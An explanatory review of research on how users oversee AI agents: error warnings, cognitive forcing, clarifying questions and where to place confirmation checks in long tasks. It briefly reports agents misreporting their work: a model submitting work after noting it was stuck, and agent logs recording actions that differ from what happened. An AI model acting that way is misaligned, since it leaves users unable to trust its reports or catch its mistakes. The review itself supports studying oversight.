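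Van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Combatting the persuasive effects of misinformation* that researchers have focused too much on whether people think misinformation is accurate and too little on their attitudes, intentions and behavior. For example, a manager could accept that the hotel figure is doubtful and still cut the travel budget because of it.

An AI answer also differs from a headline in that it may contain twenty claims, only one of them wrong. A general warning at the top leaves her to find the error, while a label beside the 14% shows her where it is. If the fact-checking program takes longer than the agent takes to write the answer, the software can warn her first only by delaying the whole answer.

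### Making people think before they see the advice

Another option is to have the user do some of the checking. Cognitive forcing is a term from medicine for measures that interrupt a quick, habitual judgment and make someone think it through, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. Applied to AI, it is meant to reduce overreliance, or following an AI's advice when it is wrong.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs on 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them. On a quarter of the questions, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing another ingredient.

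In the "update" design, people made both choices themselves, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds. In the "wait" design, they saw a message for 30 seconds claiming that the AI was processing the image. In the "on demand" design, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. Buçinca and colleagues compared these with two ordinary designs that showed the suggestion at once, one of which also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Some people also answered questions without AI.

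| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When the AI was wrong** | | | |
| Picked the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
| Made both choices correctly | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI on both choices | | 30% | 26% |
| **On all questions** | | | |
| Made both choices correctly | 17% | 35% | 33% |

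Forcing reduced overreliance when people picked the ingredient to remove. For the decision as a whole, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. People with no AI still did much better on these questions than people who used a forcing design. The three forcing designs did not differ reliably, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer asking for a first decision over a simple delay.

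Forcing also failed to improve results across all the questions, perhaps because it made people slightly less willing to accept good advice. They picked the right ingredient 57% of the time overall with forcing and 56% without it. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, people must have been right about 67% of the time with forcing when its advice was good, compared with 72% without. If that difference is real, forcing improves accuracy only when:

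19w > 5(1 − w)

Here w is the share of questions on which the AI is wrong, 19 is the gain in percentage points when it is wrong, and 5 is the loss when it is right. The gain and loss balance when w is about 21%. This rough estimate suggests that forcing people to think about every answer from a mostly reliable AI could do more harm than good, unless its rare errors are much more serious than the mistakes people make by rejecting good advice.

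The paper's summary reports that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The evidence for this is mainly correlational. People who trusted the system more, or were keener to use it, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. On average, people rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but their ratings of trust, preference and difficulty did not differ reliably.

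The benefit also varied between people. Among those who enjoy demanding mental work, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions when the advice was wrong from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

Asking people for a first decision is like putting a tag after a headline, in that they commit themselves before they learn the answer. The order sounds reversed only because people are judging a headline in one experiment and an AI's suggestion in the other. A designer who wants the same effect with a chatbot should ask for the user's own view before showing the answer. Correcting the answer after the user has read it won't have that effect unless the user judged it before seeing the correction.

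### Questions about the AI's plan

An agent's answer may be a plan followed by a long document, which takes longer to review than a choice of ingredient. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on this kind of work by having 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

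After seeing both the plan and the draft, participants rated how ready the work was. One group then picked a step in the plan and identified what the AI had assumed. Another chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for signs that participants had noticed the error.

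Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions were the most effective at reducing overreliance, but their results don't show that these questions worked better than no questions. People who answered them accepted faulty work less often than people who considered what might fail, but no group differed reliably from the control group. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of giving accurate feedback were 55% lower with questions about assumptions than with no questions.

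The experiment also cannot show whether it is better to check the plan or the draft, because the questions were about the plan but came after people had seen both. To compare the two, researchers could show some people only the plan and question them before the AI writes the draft, and question others only once they have the draft. Checking the plan first might prevent wasted work, but an error may be easier to spot in the finished text.

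The researchers also watched 12 other people do some of the tasks while thinking aloud. Four started with the plan, five started with the draft, and three mainly used the plan for reference. The questions prompted people to return to steps they had skipped and source material they had overlooked, but the larger experiment found no reliable improvement in how many errors participants caught.

### Friction in every turn

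Designers can also build the effort into each exchange with a chatbot. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) defines a "friction" as a deliberate constraint that slows, limits or redirects how people use the chatbot's replies. In the study, twenty-four people each wrote eight short answers to essay questions. They used a different friction for each of six answers, an ordinary chatbot for one, and no AI for one.

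| Friction | What it required | Rise in sense of ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Think Multiplier | Write at least 20 words to get a reply about half as long | 1.92 |
| User Echo | Draft an answer before the chatbot replies | 1.04 |
| Hold Reveal | Hold down four keys to see the reply | 1.00 |
| Timer Lockout | Unlock the reply for 15 seconds at a time | 1.21 |
| Less is More | Work with one sentence per reply | 1.38 |
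| Elenchus | Respond to questions, because the chatbot gives no answers | 2.25 |

The last column compares each friction with the ordinary chatbot on how strongly people felt the writing was their own. The chatbot averaged 2 out of 5, and writing without AI raised this by 2.71 points.

Every friction also increased people's workload and slowed them down compared with the ordinary chatbot, with which they finished in 3.15 minutes on average. Think Multiplier added 3.41 minutes. People also took longer on average with every friction than when they wrote without AI.

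After writing, being interviewed and doing some arithmetic, people tried to recall what they had written. They scored 0.38 out of 1 for text written with the ordinary chatbot and 0.88 for text written alone. Elenchus raised the chatbot score by 0.40, and every other friction except User Echo also reliably improved it. In a separate test, where people had to recognise their own sentences among alternatives, only Elenchus and Less is More reliably improved accuracy.

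The result for User Echo is surprising because User Echo is the friction most like the "update" design and has people commit to an answer first. Chen and Gero suggest that people could still copy finished prose from the chatbot after writing their own draft. If so, a first attempt may not help memory much unless people also have to work with the chatbot's response. But the experiment had 24 participants, so it may have missed a smaller benefit.

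Some participants got around the constraints. One padded prompts for Think Multiplier with repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. Participants also disagreed about whether the frictions helped. One found the questions in Elenchus useful for deciding what to think about, while another had already settled on an argument and only wanted facts to support it.

The study did not measure overreliance. Chen and Gero did not plant errors in the replies or test whether people caught any. Better recall and a stronger sense of ownership don't show that people checked the text more carefully, because someone can remember a false claim and feel that it is their own.

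### Learning, acting and sending

If the finance manager wants to get better at spotting implausible figures, she should judge each one before she learns whether it is right. The software could ask her how plausible a 14% rise in hotel prices seems, then show her what the fact-checking program found. The headline experiments give some support for this order, but nobody seems to have tried it with AI answers and later tested what users learned.

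If a user is going to use a figure straight away, the warning should be there when she reads it. Grady and colleagues found that a warning covering the headline had no reliable advantage at first over one underneath it, so a label beside the figure is probably enough, and it also shows her which claim to doubt. Asking for her own estimate first makes more sense where the AI is often wrong or a mistake would be expensive. Even then, she needs some basis for an estimate. Guessing hotel prices in a city she has never visited would take time and give her little to compare with the answer.

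For an action that she can't undo, such as emailing the report to the board, the check has to come before the action, wherever the first warning appeared. When she tries to send the email, the software should hold it until she has dealt with the doubtful figure, and repeat the warning if she read the answer days earlier. In Grady and colleagues' experiment, people who had seen clear warnings on false headlines believed many of them two weeks later, when the headlines appeared without warnings. A figure that she copies from a chat into a report also loses its warning, unless the software copies the warning too.

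## When should an AI agent ask a clarifying question?

If a finance manager asks an agent for a quarterly sales report without specifying whether "sales" should include returned goods, the agent can ask her or guess. Asking may interrupt her work on the budget, but guessing may lead the agent to build every table on the wrong basis. A check on the finished report can catch the mistake, but by then the agent has already done the work.

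### What an answer is worth

Value of information is how much better the expected outcome becomes when someone supplies a missing fact before a decision. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use it to decide whether an agent should ask or act. The agent lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It then compares the result it can expect if it acts now with the result it can expect after an answer:

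VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

Here V(b) is the expected outcome of the agent's best action given its current beliefs, p(y) is the probability that the user answers question q with y, and V(b_y) is the expected outcome after the agent takes that answer into account. The agent should ask if VoI(q) is greater than the burden the question places on the user.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the manager wants returns left out. A report on the right basis is worth 100 units to her, and one on the wrong basis is worth 20. If the agent acts now, it should leave returns out, and the expected value is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76 units. If it asks first, the expected value is 100. Her answer is therefore worth 24 units, and the agent should ask if she would lose less than that by being interrupted. If the agent were 95% sure, her answer would be worth only 4 units.

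Uncertainty alone is not a reason to ask. Suppose the agent could show sales both with and without returns. The user would value that slightly cluttered report at 95 units whichever figure she wanted, compared with 100 for a report showing only that figure. The agent is still unsure which figure she wants, but her answer is now worth only 5 units because the agent no longer has to guess.

### How the value runs down

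Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, propose that an answer loses value as the agent commits itself to work that depends on the missing fact:

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) × (1 − C(t))

VoI(0) is what the answer is worth before the agent starts, and C(t) is the share of the work already committed at time t.

Suppose the sales report takes 40 steps. The agent spends the first ten finding the right tables, which it would do the same way whatever the answer. The other 30 depend on the definition of sales. After step 10, C is still zero and the answer can be worth the full 24 units. After step 25, the agent has done half of the dependent work, so the answer is worth at most 12 units, and after step 34 it is worth at most 4.8.

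We can also use these numbers to estimate how long the question can wait for the manager's next breakpoint. Suppose an interruption does 10 units of harm in the middle of a calculation and 2 at a breakpoint. From step 10 onwards, the answer's value falls by about 0.8 units with each step, so waiting is better if she reaches a breakpoint within ten steps. If the agent can work on something unrelated in the meantime, such as the report's layout, the answer's value doesn't fall during the wait.

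This example measures C as the share of the dependent work that the agent has finished. Gulati and colleagues define it as the fraction of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing fact. Taken literally, their definition would make an answer worthless after the agent's first action if that action depended on the missing fact. The bound also assumes that the agent can't undo its work. An agent can't undo a sent email, but it can often rerun a database query in seconds, in which case a late answer may be worth more than the bound allows.

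### Supplying the fact at different moments

To measure how quickly answers lose value, Gulati and colleagues used 84 tasks with something missing from the instructions. The tasks came from Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, who had removed pieces of information from complete instructions and run agents to see whether each removal mattered. They sorted the missing information into four kinds:

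- goal, such as whether the manager wants a spreadsheet or slides
- input, such as which database holds the sales
- constraint, such as a rule to leave out small orders
- context, such as who "the board" is

Gulati and colleagues expected information about goals and context to lose value fastest, because it shapes everything the agent does afterwards. They expected information about inputs to lose value gradually, since an agent can partly make up for missing inputs by exploring its environment.

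The tasks came from three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests whether agents can use software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro tests whether agents can repair code. In some runs the agent had complete instructions from the start, and in others a fact was missing and never supplied. In the rest, a message supplied the missing fact 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the task, measured against the number of actions the same model took with complete instructions. The agents could not ask for it. The experiment included more than 6,000 runs, with three attempts at each condition and four models, one of which ran only on MCP-Atlas.

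The table shows how often at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

| Benchmark and missing fact | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Complete instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
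| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

On MCP-Atlas, removing the goal information cut success from 80% to 40%. Supplying it 10% of the way through the task recovered about 95% of that loss, but supplying it 30% of the way through recovered only 25%. For input information, the corresponding figures were about 54% and 13%.

The MCP-Atlas tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so an answer at the 10% point came after the first or second action, almost before the work began. The samples were also small. Each goal figure covers 18 combinations of task and model, so the fall from 78% to 50% is a difference of five combinations.

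Results on SWE-Bench Pro were very different. Goal information recovered about 95% of the gap even at the 70% point, and input information still recovered 60% at the 90% point. Some early answers led to better results than complete instructions did. Gulati and colleagues attribute this partly to chance and partly to a separate message standing out more than the same words in a long prompt.

### Is a late answer worse than none?

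Gulati and colleagues conclude in their summary that supplying any kind of information after the midpoint "degrades performance below never asking at all". Their tables contradict this for goal, input and constraint information on SWE-Bench Pro, where late answers were better than none at every point tested. For example, agents succeeded 68% of the time when they got constraint information at the 90% point and 56% of the time when they never got it.

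The clearest support for the claim comes from input information on MCP-Atlas, where success was 33% with no answer and 25% with an answer at the 90% point, a difference of about two combinations out of 28. Goal information on MCP-Atlas ended one percentage point below no answer. Constraint information made no difference on that benchmark even when the agent had it from the start, and agents rarely succeeded on TheAgentCompany even with complete instructions. The significance tests can't settle whether the claim is true because they tested only for improvements over no answer. Improvements were reliable only for goal and constraint information provided by the 30% point, in tasks that agents always failed without the missing fact.

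On MCP-Atlas, goal information recovered a larger share of its gap than input information at the 30% point, and a similar share at the 50% point. This does not fit the summary's claim that goal information loses nearly all its value after the 10% point while input information keeps its value until about halfway. That contrast comes mostly from goal information being much more valuable at the very start.

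Another experiment suggests that late information usually helps. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, simulated users added a necessary detail when an agent was about 60% of the way through a web task. All six models succeeded more often with the detail than without it. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 91 of 165 tasks with the detail, up from 22, and the weakest model, Mistral Large 3, completed 36, up from 14. Of the 22 tasks Opus completed without the detail, it failed only one when the detail was added.

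Agents can waste work when an answer arrives late. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that got the missing fact at the 10% point had taken an average of 0.7 actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken, compared with 10.4 at the 90% point. Some of those actions may have taught the agent something useful, so the waste is probably smaller than the count. The agent's work is also often easy to redo, and the evidence doesn't justify withholding an answer just because it is late.

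### When models choose for themselves

Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each on TheAgentCompany.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | |

Gemini's failure to ask is striking because the models had been told that information might be missing and that they should ask for it. When the other models asked, they usually did so near the middle of a session, after doing much of the work that an earlier question could have saved. Models that asked more often did not succeed more often. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but succeeded in 3% of sessions, compared with 11% for Claude, though the two differ in many other ways.

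These rates depend heavily on the tasks and the instructions. When Pu and colleagues tested the same three models on tasks from TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. On MCP-Atlas, Claude asked 266 questions over 300 trials when they told it that its user was sitting with it and waiting to help, and 124 when they described the user as a busy executive. In the busy-executive condition, it kept about 65% of the improvement that asking had brought.

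Pu and colleagues then had a language model look for faults in the questions. In trials where an agent asked something, the judge found problems with timing or strategy at most 4% of the time. It found problems with the quality of the question in 45% to 97% of those trials, most often because the agent had combined several questions into one. A judge reading a transcript can't tell how the task would have gone with an earlier question, so it may have missed many timing faults. Still, a well-timed question may achieve little if the user doesn't understand what the agent needs.

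*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes an agent that had to find a company's operating loss carryforward in a table covering two years. One version asked for "more context", learned nothing new and gave the wrong figure. Another asked which year the user meant and gave the correct figure.

All three models in the free sessions date from late 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the timing experiment on their successors. Newer models do seem to ask better questions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, eight models handled simulated customer-service requests. On telecom problems, GPT-4.1 asked an average of 5.7 questions and scored 5.5 points higher than it did without asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that its coding agent,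 Claude Code, stops to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. Neither result shows whether the questions came at the best time.

### Gaps that appear only during the work

Even if answers are most useful at the start, an agent often can't ask every question then because it doesn't yet know what to ask. The finance manager's agent may discover only after opening the database that it records returns in two ways.

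*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests when agents ask for clarification, using 300 programming and database tasks. Each task had three to five gaps, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" with no definition of quick. Agents could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions aimed at one of the gaps. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 raised 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the written request. Contradictions in the request were easier to spot in advance, but most missing or ambiguous details became apparent only when the agent looked at the data.

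Exploring gave the agents a chance to notice gaps, but they missed many. The four models tested solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks when given all the facts, but the best solved 39% when it had to ask for them. On programming tasks, the best score fell from 85% to 9%. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude often noticed, but sometimes wrote that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

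An agent could find more gaps by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues score both recall, the share of gaps an agent asks about, and precision, the share of its questions that address a gap. The combined score is their harmonic mean:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that finds 80% of the gaps but asks 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, scores 14.5%. When the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with rewards for relevant questions and penalties for irrelevant ones, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa.

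These findings can be reconciled with Gulati and colleagues'. The missing fact loses value only as the agent does work that depends on it, and reading a database usually doesn't. The manager's agent could spend its first minute looking at the tables, then ask about returns before building anything. At that point, she might still be at the chat window and not have started another task.

### Rules for deciding when to ask

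Dong and colleagues turned the value-of-information formula into a working method. A language model estimates how likely each possible answer to a question is, predicts how each answer would change its choice, and asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a fixed penalty. They tested the method with simulated users on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping.

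The method asks more questions when more is at stake. A correct diagnosis earned ten times the reward of correctly guessing an animal, so the agent kept asking about symptoms after a rule based on confidence alone would have stopped. Dong and colleagues compared the method with the best-tuned versions of simpler rules, such as asking a fixed number of questions. In a test that combined the animal and medical games, the method scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 units per question, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. But with a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, worse than asking no questions, because it overestimated the value of the answers. Such errors matter most when the penalty for interrupting is high.

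*Ask Less, Ask Better* adapted this method for customer-service agents, but it did not reduce the burden on users. A hard limit of one to three questions per task worked better, cutting the paper's measure of burden by 36% to 73% while keeping 86% to 94% of the agents' score. Agents earned much of that score without asking anything, though, and the limits kept a smaller share of the improvement that came from asking, between 49% and 80%.

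A limit controls how many questions an agent asks but not which ones, so the same researchers added a review step in which the agent checks each question against a record of what the user has told it and what it has found out. This reduced the burden by another 13%, mostly by removing questions that weren't worth asking. Without the record, the review removed good and bad questions alike.

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, address the slightly different question of when a proactive assistant should offer help. It should speak only if the probability that the user will accept is at least:

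cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + probability that help is needed × cost of staying silent when it is)

Suppose that staying silent when a manager needs help is three times as bad as interrupting her for nothing. If the probability that she needs help is 0.9, the assistant should speak when there is at least a 27% chance that she will welcome it. If the probability is 0.2, that threshold rises to 63%. To save computing time, the assistant thinks longer only when its estimate is close to the threshold.

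On a test made from records of people coding, writing and going about daily life, 23% of the offers from Fu and colleagues' trained model were false alarms, compared with about 50% for earlier systems built for the purpose. The model they started from already had a rate of 27%, so most of that difference did not come from their method. Their training mainly made the model miss fewer occasions when help was wanted. The formula also needs good estimates, since the changing threshold by itself did worse than a fixed threshold of 0.5.

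Other researchers have separated the decision to ask from the wording of the question. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), one model writes both a question and an answer, and a second model, trained separately, chooses which to send. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports that a dedicated questioning model raised agents' success rate by an average of 3.7% and added about 0.3 steps per task.

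### What questions do to the person who answers them

All these methods need an estimate of how much a question burdens the user, but none of the studies measured this. Dong and colleagues assumed that every question is equally burdensome. Pu and colleagues list interruption, delay and lost trust as burdens but leave measuring them to future work. In Gulati and colleagues' experiment, the missing facts arrived without anyone being asked.

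In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, two annotators read pairs of conversations and judged which would be more tiring for the user. When both conversations had the same number of questions, they usually judged the one whose questions were less worth asking to be more tiring, and the length of the questions made little difference. But the annotators were reading transcripts rather than interrupting their own work to answer.

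Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, studied people who answered clarifying questions. They gave 180 participants three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. The AI first asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences. Two of the three recommendations each person received broke one of the stated requirements.

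| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 s | 55 s |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check, from 1 to 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

Participants found the questions useful and didn't mind them. When asked whether answering took extra effort, they gave an average rating of 2.8 out of 7. But afterwards they checked less and accepted more faulty recommendations.

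People were especially likely to miss a fault in the part of the decision that the AI had asked about. For example, someone who had said they would install the lock themselves might be recommended a suitable lock that took two weeks to arrive. People accepted 60% of recommendations with this kind of fault, compared with 43% when the fault was in a part the AI had not asked about. Zheng and colleagues suggest that once people have discussed something with the AI and seen their answer reflected in the result, they treat it as settled. But the recommendations also fitted people's preferences better in the parts the AI had asked about, which could also explain the difference, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

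A question meant to prevent one error may make the user less likely to catch another. If the manager tells the agent to leave out returns, she may read the sales table less carefully because it follows her instruction. The agent should check the table against her other requirements itself, and her earlier answer should not count as approval of the result in a later check on completed steps.

Zheng and colleagues always asked their questions before the recommendation, when participants had no other work to do. The low effort ratings therefore don't show how much a question disrupts someone who is halfway through preparing a budget. Researchers could test this by giving people a task of their own while an agent works on another, and varying both how far the agent has got and whether the person is at a breakpoint. They would need to record the resumption lag, any mistakes in the person's own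 task, the quality of the answer, and the work the agent had to redo. Designers could then calculate whether an agent should ask now or wait, using measurements of the disruption instead of an invented value.

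## Where in a long task should an agent stop for confirmation?

Once the finance manager has told the agent to leave out returned goods, it can start on the 40 steps of the sales report. If she checked every step as the agent finished it, she would catch a mistake before any later step depended on it, but the agent would interrupt her work on the budget 40 times. Checking only the finished report would interrupt her once, but if the agent had picked the wrong quarter in step 3, it would have to redo almost everything. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time has only a 45% chance of completing all 40 without a mistake.

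Between these extremes, a designer can choose a few confirmation points, which are places in a task where the agent stops and the user checks its work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out which confirmation points save the most time.

### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

The researchers began by watching eight people use existing agents for five tasks, such as booking a hotel, editing an advertisement and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Participants checked every step of the first task and only the results of the other four. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Checking every step was also unpopular, and one participant said, "I'd rather do it myself." One of the agents let people take control at any time, but six participants said this still left them unsure when to look.

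People usually dealt with the agents' mistakes in the same four stages:

- **Confirm:** They compared the final screenshot with what they had asked for.
- **Diagnose:** If something was wrong, they went back to the beginning and looked through the steps in order until they found the first mistake.
- **Correct:** They told the agent how to fix that step.
- **Redo:** They waited while the agent repeated the work from that step onwards.

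People reached the diagnosis stage in 35 of the 40 trials and the correction stage in 33. Diagnosis was sometimes awkward because the agents' logs were unreliable. In one travel task, the log recorded a click on July 4th while the screenshot showed July 9th. A few people took shortcuts. Two who knew the cooking game Overcooked well went straight to the important moments, and in two invoice trials, people downloaded the spreadsheet and fixed it themselves.

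### The expected time of a schedule

Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i and will next check after step j. In slightly simplified notation, the expected time she still has to spend on the task is:

T(i, j) = c(j) + P(i, j) B(j) + Σ F(i, m) [D(i, m) + f(m) + R(m, j) + B(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j, because the first mistake could be at any of them.

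| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c(j) | Time to confirm the work at step j |
| p(k) | Probability that the agent gets step k right, if all earlier steps are right |
| P(i, j) | Probability that every step from i + 1 to j is right, found by multiplying their values of p |
| F(i, m) | Probability that the first mistake is at step m, which is P(i, m − 1) × (1 − p(m)) |
| D(i, m) | Time to diagnose the mistake by looking at each step from i + 1 to m |
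| f(m) | Time to tell the agent how to correct step m |
| R(m, j) | Time for the agent to redo steps m to j |
| B(i) | Expected time still to spend after step i with the best choice of later checks, which is the smallest T(i, j) |

If the work is right, the user carries on from step j. If it is wrong, she finds the first mistake, corrects it, waits for the agent to redo the work, and carries on from the last good step, m − 1. The redone step can fail again.

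The software works backwards from the last step, N, to find the best confirmation points. The user always checks step N and has nothing left to do after confirming it, so B(N) is zero. The software then finds the best next check for a user who has confirmed everything up to step N − 1, then N − 2, and so on back to the start. Each answer uses the ones already found, so the software doesn't have to try every possible schedule.

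The formula leaves out the agent's first attempt at each step, which takes the same time wherever the checks fall. The search can also omit f(m), because the user has to correct every mistake eventually.

### A task with two steps

Suppose an agent has a two-step task and gets each step right with probability 0.8. Confirming the work, looking back at a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time.

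Start with the second step, assuming that the user has already confirmed the first. She spends one unit checking. There is a 0.2 chance of a mistake, which takes one unit to diagnose and one to redo, and then she is back where she started:

B(1) = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 1 + B(1)), so B(1) = 1.4 / 0.8 = 1.75

If she checks after each step, each step takes 1.75 units, for a total of 3.5.

If she checks only at the end, there is a 0.2 chance that the first step is wrong. She then looks at one step, the agent redoes two, and she is back at the start. There is a 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 chance that only the second step is wrong. In that case, she looks at two steps, the agent redoes one, and she still has the 1.75 units for the second step ahead of her. Calling the total E:

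E = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 2 + E) + 0.16 × (2 + 1 + 1.75), so E = 2.36 / 0.8 = 2.95

A single check at the end is therefore faster. With a less reliable agent that gets each step right half the time, B(1) is 2 / 0.5 = 4, so checking after each step takes 8 units. One check at the end takes longer:

E = 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 2 + E) + 0.25 × (2 + 1 + 4), so E = 4.25 / 0.5 = 8.5

Now suppose that every check also takes one unit to reorient the user, who has been doing something else. Each check takes two units instead of one, and B(1) becomes 3 / 0.5 = 6. Checking after each step takes 12 units, while checking at the end takes:

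E = 2 + 0.5 × (1 + 2 + E) + 0.25 × (2 + 1 + 6), so E = 5.75 / 0.5 = 11.5

| Chance that each step is right | Time per check | One check at the end | A check after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | **2.95** | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 8.5 | **8** |
| 0.5 | 2, including reorientation | **11.5** | 12 |

The best choice flips because mistakes lead to repeat checks. When the agent has a 50% chance of getting a step right, the user makes an average of four checks if she checks after each step and three if she waits until the end. Reorientation adds one unit of time per check. Without reorientation, checking after each step is faster when the agent gets a step right less than about 62% of the time. Reorientation lowers that threshold to about 41%.

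### Trying it on 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested their model with 48 people from a university community. A simulated agent filled a shopping cart, edited images or played Overcooked, and made preset mistakes copied from real agents, such as failing to replace an item that was out of stock. Everyone did each kind of task twice with different content, once with the model's confirmation points and once with a single check at the end. The mistake came at the same place both times.

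| Task | Steps | Assumed chance that each step is right | Check at the end only | Intermediate checks | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 273 s | 225 s | 17.44% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 233 s | 216 s | 7.46% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 314 s | 265 s | 15.64% |
| All tasks | | | 265 s | 229 s | 13.54% |

The result for Overcooked is the least certain, because its reported statistics imply that the analysis covered 41 people instead of 48.

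Nearly all the benefit of intermediate checks came when the agent went wrong early. The checks reduced the time taken by about 29% for early mistakes and about 2% for mistakes in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% for late ones. Each check was also 38% quicker on average with the intermediate schedule, since people had only a few recent steps to consider.

Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred one check at the end, and two had no preference. Most disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow, but they had no other work for the checks to interrupt.

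The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because every run in the comparison contained a mistake. By the model's accuracy figures, about a third of runs would have no mistakes, and intermediate checks can only slow those runs down. With the accuracy assumed for image editing, the first mistake would occur in the first third of the task in 31% of runs, the middle third in 22% and the last third in 15%. If checks slow a run without mistakes as much as one with a late mistake, the average saving would be about 7%.

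Zhou and colleagues used only simulations to compare their schedule with checking every step. In those simulations, tasks took longer when checks were too frequent or too rare. Their schedule was only slightly faster than the best random schedule, so the number of checks seems to matter more than their exact positions, at least when all steps are equally risky. When the researchers simulated a task with a group of unreliable steps in the middle, the model put more of its checks there.

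### Better agents and busier users

The accuracy figures came from older agents. One agent in the first study, ChatGPT agent, no longer exists, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page directs people to its replacement, ChatGPT Work. In a simulated 16-step task, the model's recommended schedule was a check after nearly every step when the agent was right 70% of the time or less, and a single check at the end when it was right 99% of the time.

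Better agents also take on longer tasks, so they may still need intermediate checks. When mistakes are rare, the formula implies that the best number of steps between checks is roughly:

n = √(2c / (e(d + r)))

Here e is the share of steps the agent gets wrong, c is the time for a check (10 seconds in the simulation), d is the time to look back at one step (3 seconds), and r is the time to redo it (10 seconds). With those times, an agent that gets 1% of steps wrong should stop about every 12 steps, and one that gets 0.1% wrong should stop about every 39. To go ten times as long between checks, an agent has to make mistakes a hundred times less often.

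This calculation treats the time the agent spends redoing work as time lost to the user. That was true of the participants, who spent 78% of each task waiting for the agent. But the finance manager can work on her budget while the agent repeats its steps. If redoing takes none of her time, one check at the end of the two-step task is faster even when the agent is right only half the time, at 5.5 units compared with 6. She also has to find her place in the budget after every check. Both factors favor fewer checks for someone busy with other work, unless she needs the report soon.

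### Mistakes that look like success

The model assumes that a user who checks faulty work will notice the error. Even in the first study, people failed to identify a mistake in five of the 40 trials. In three of those, they saw that something had gone wrong in Overcooked but expected the agent to fix it later.

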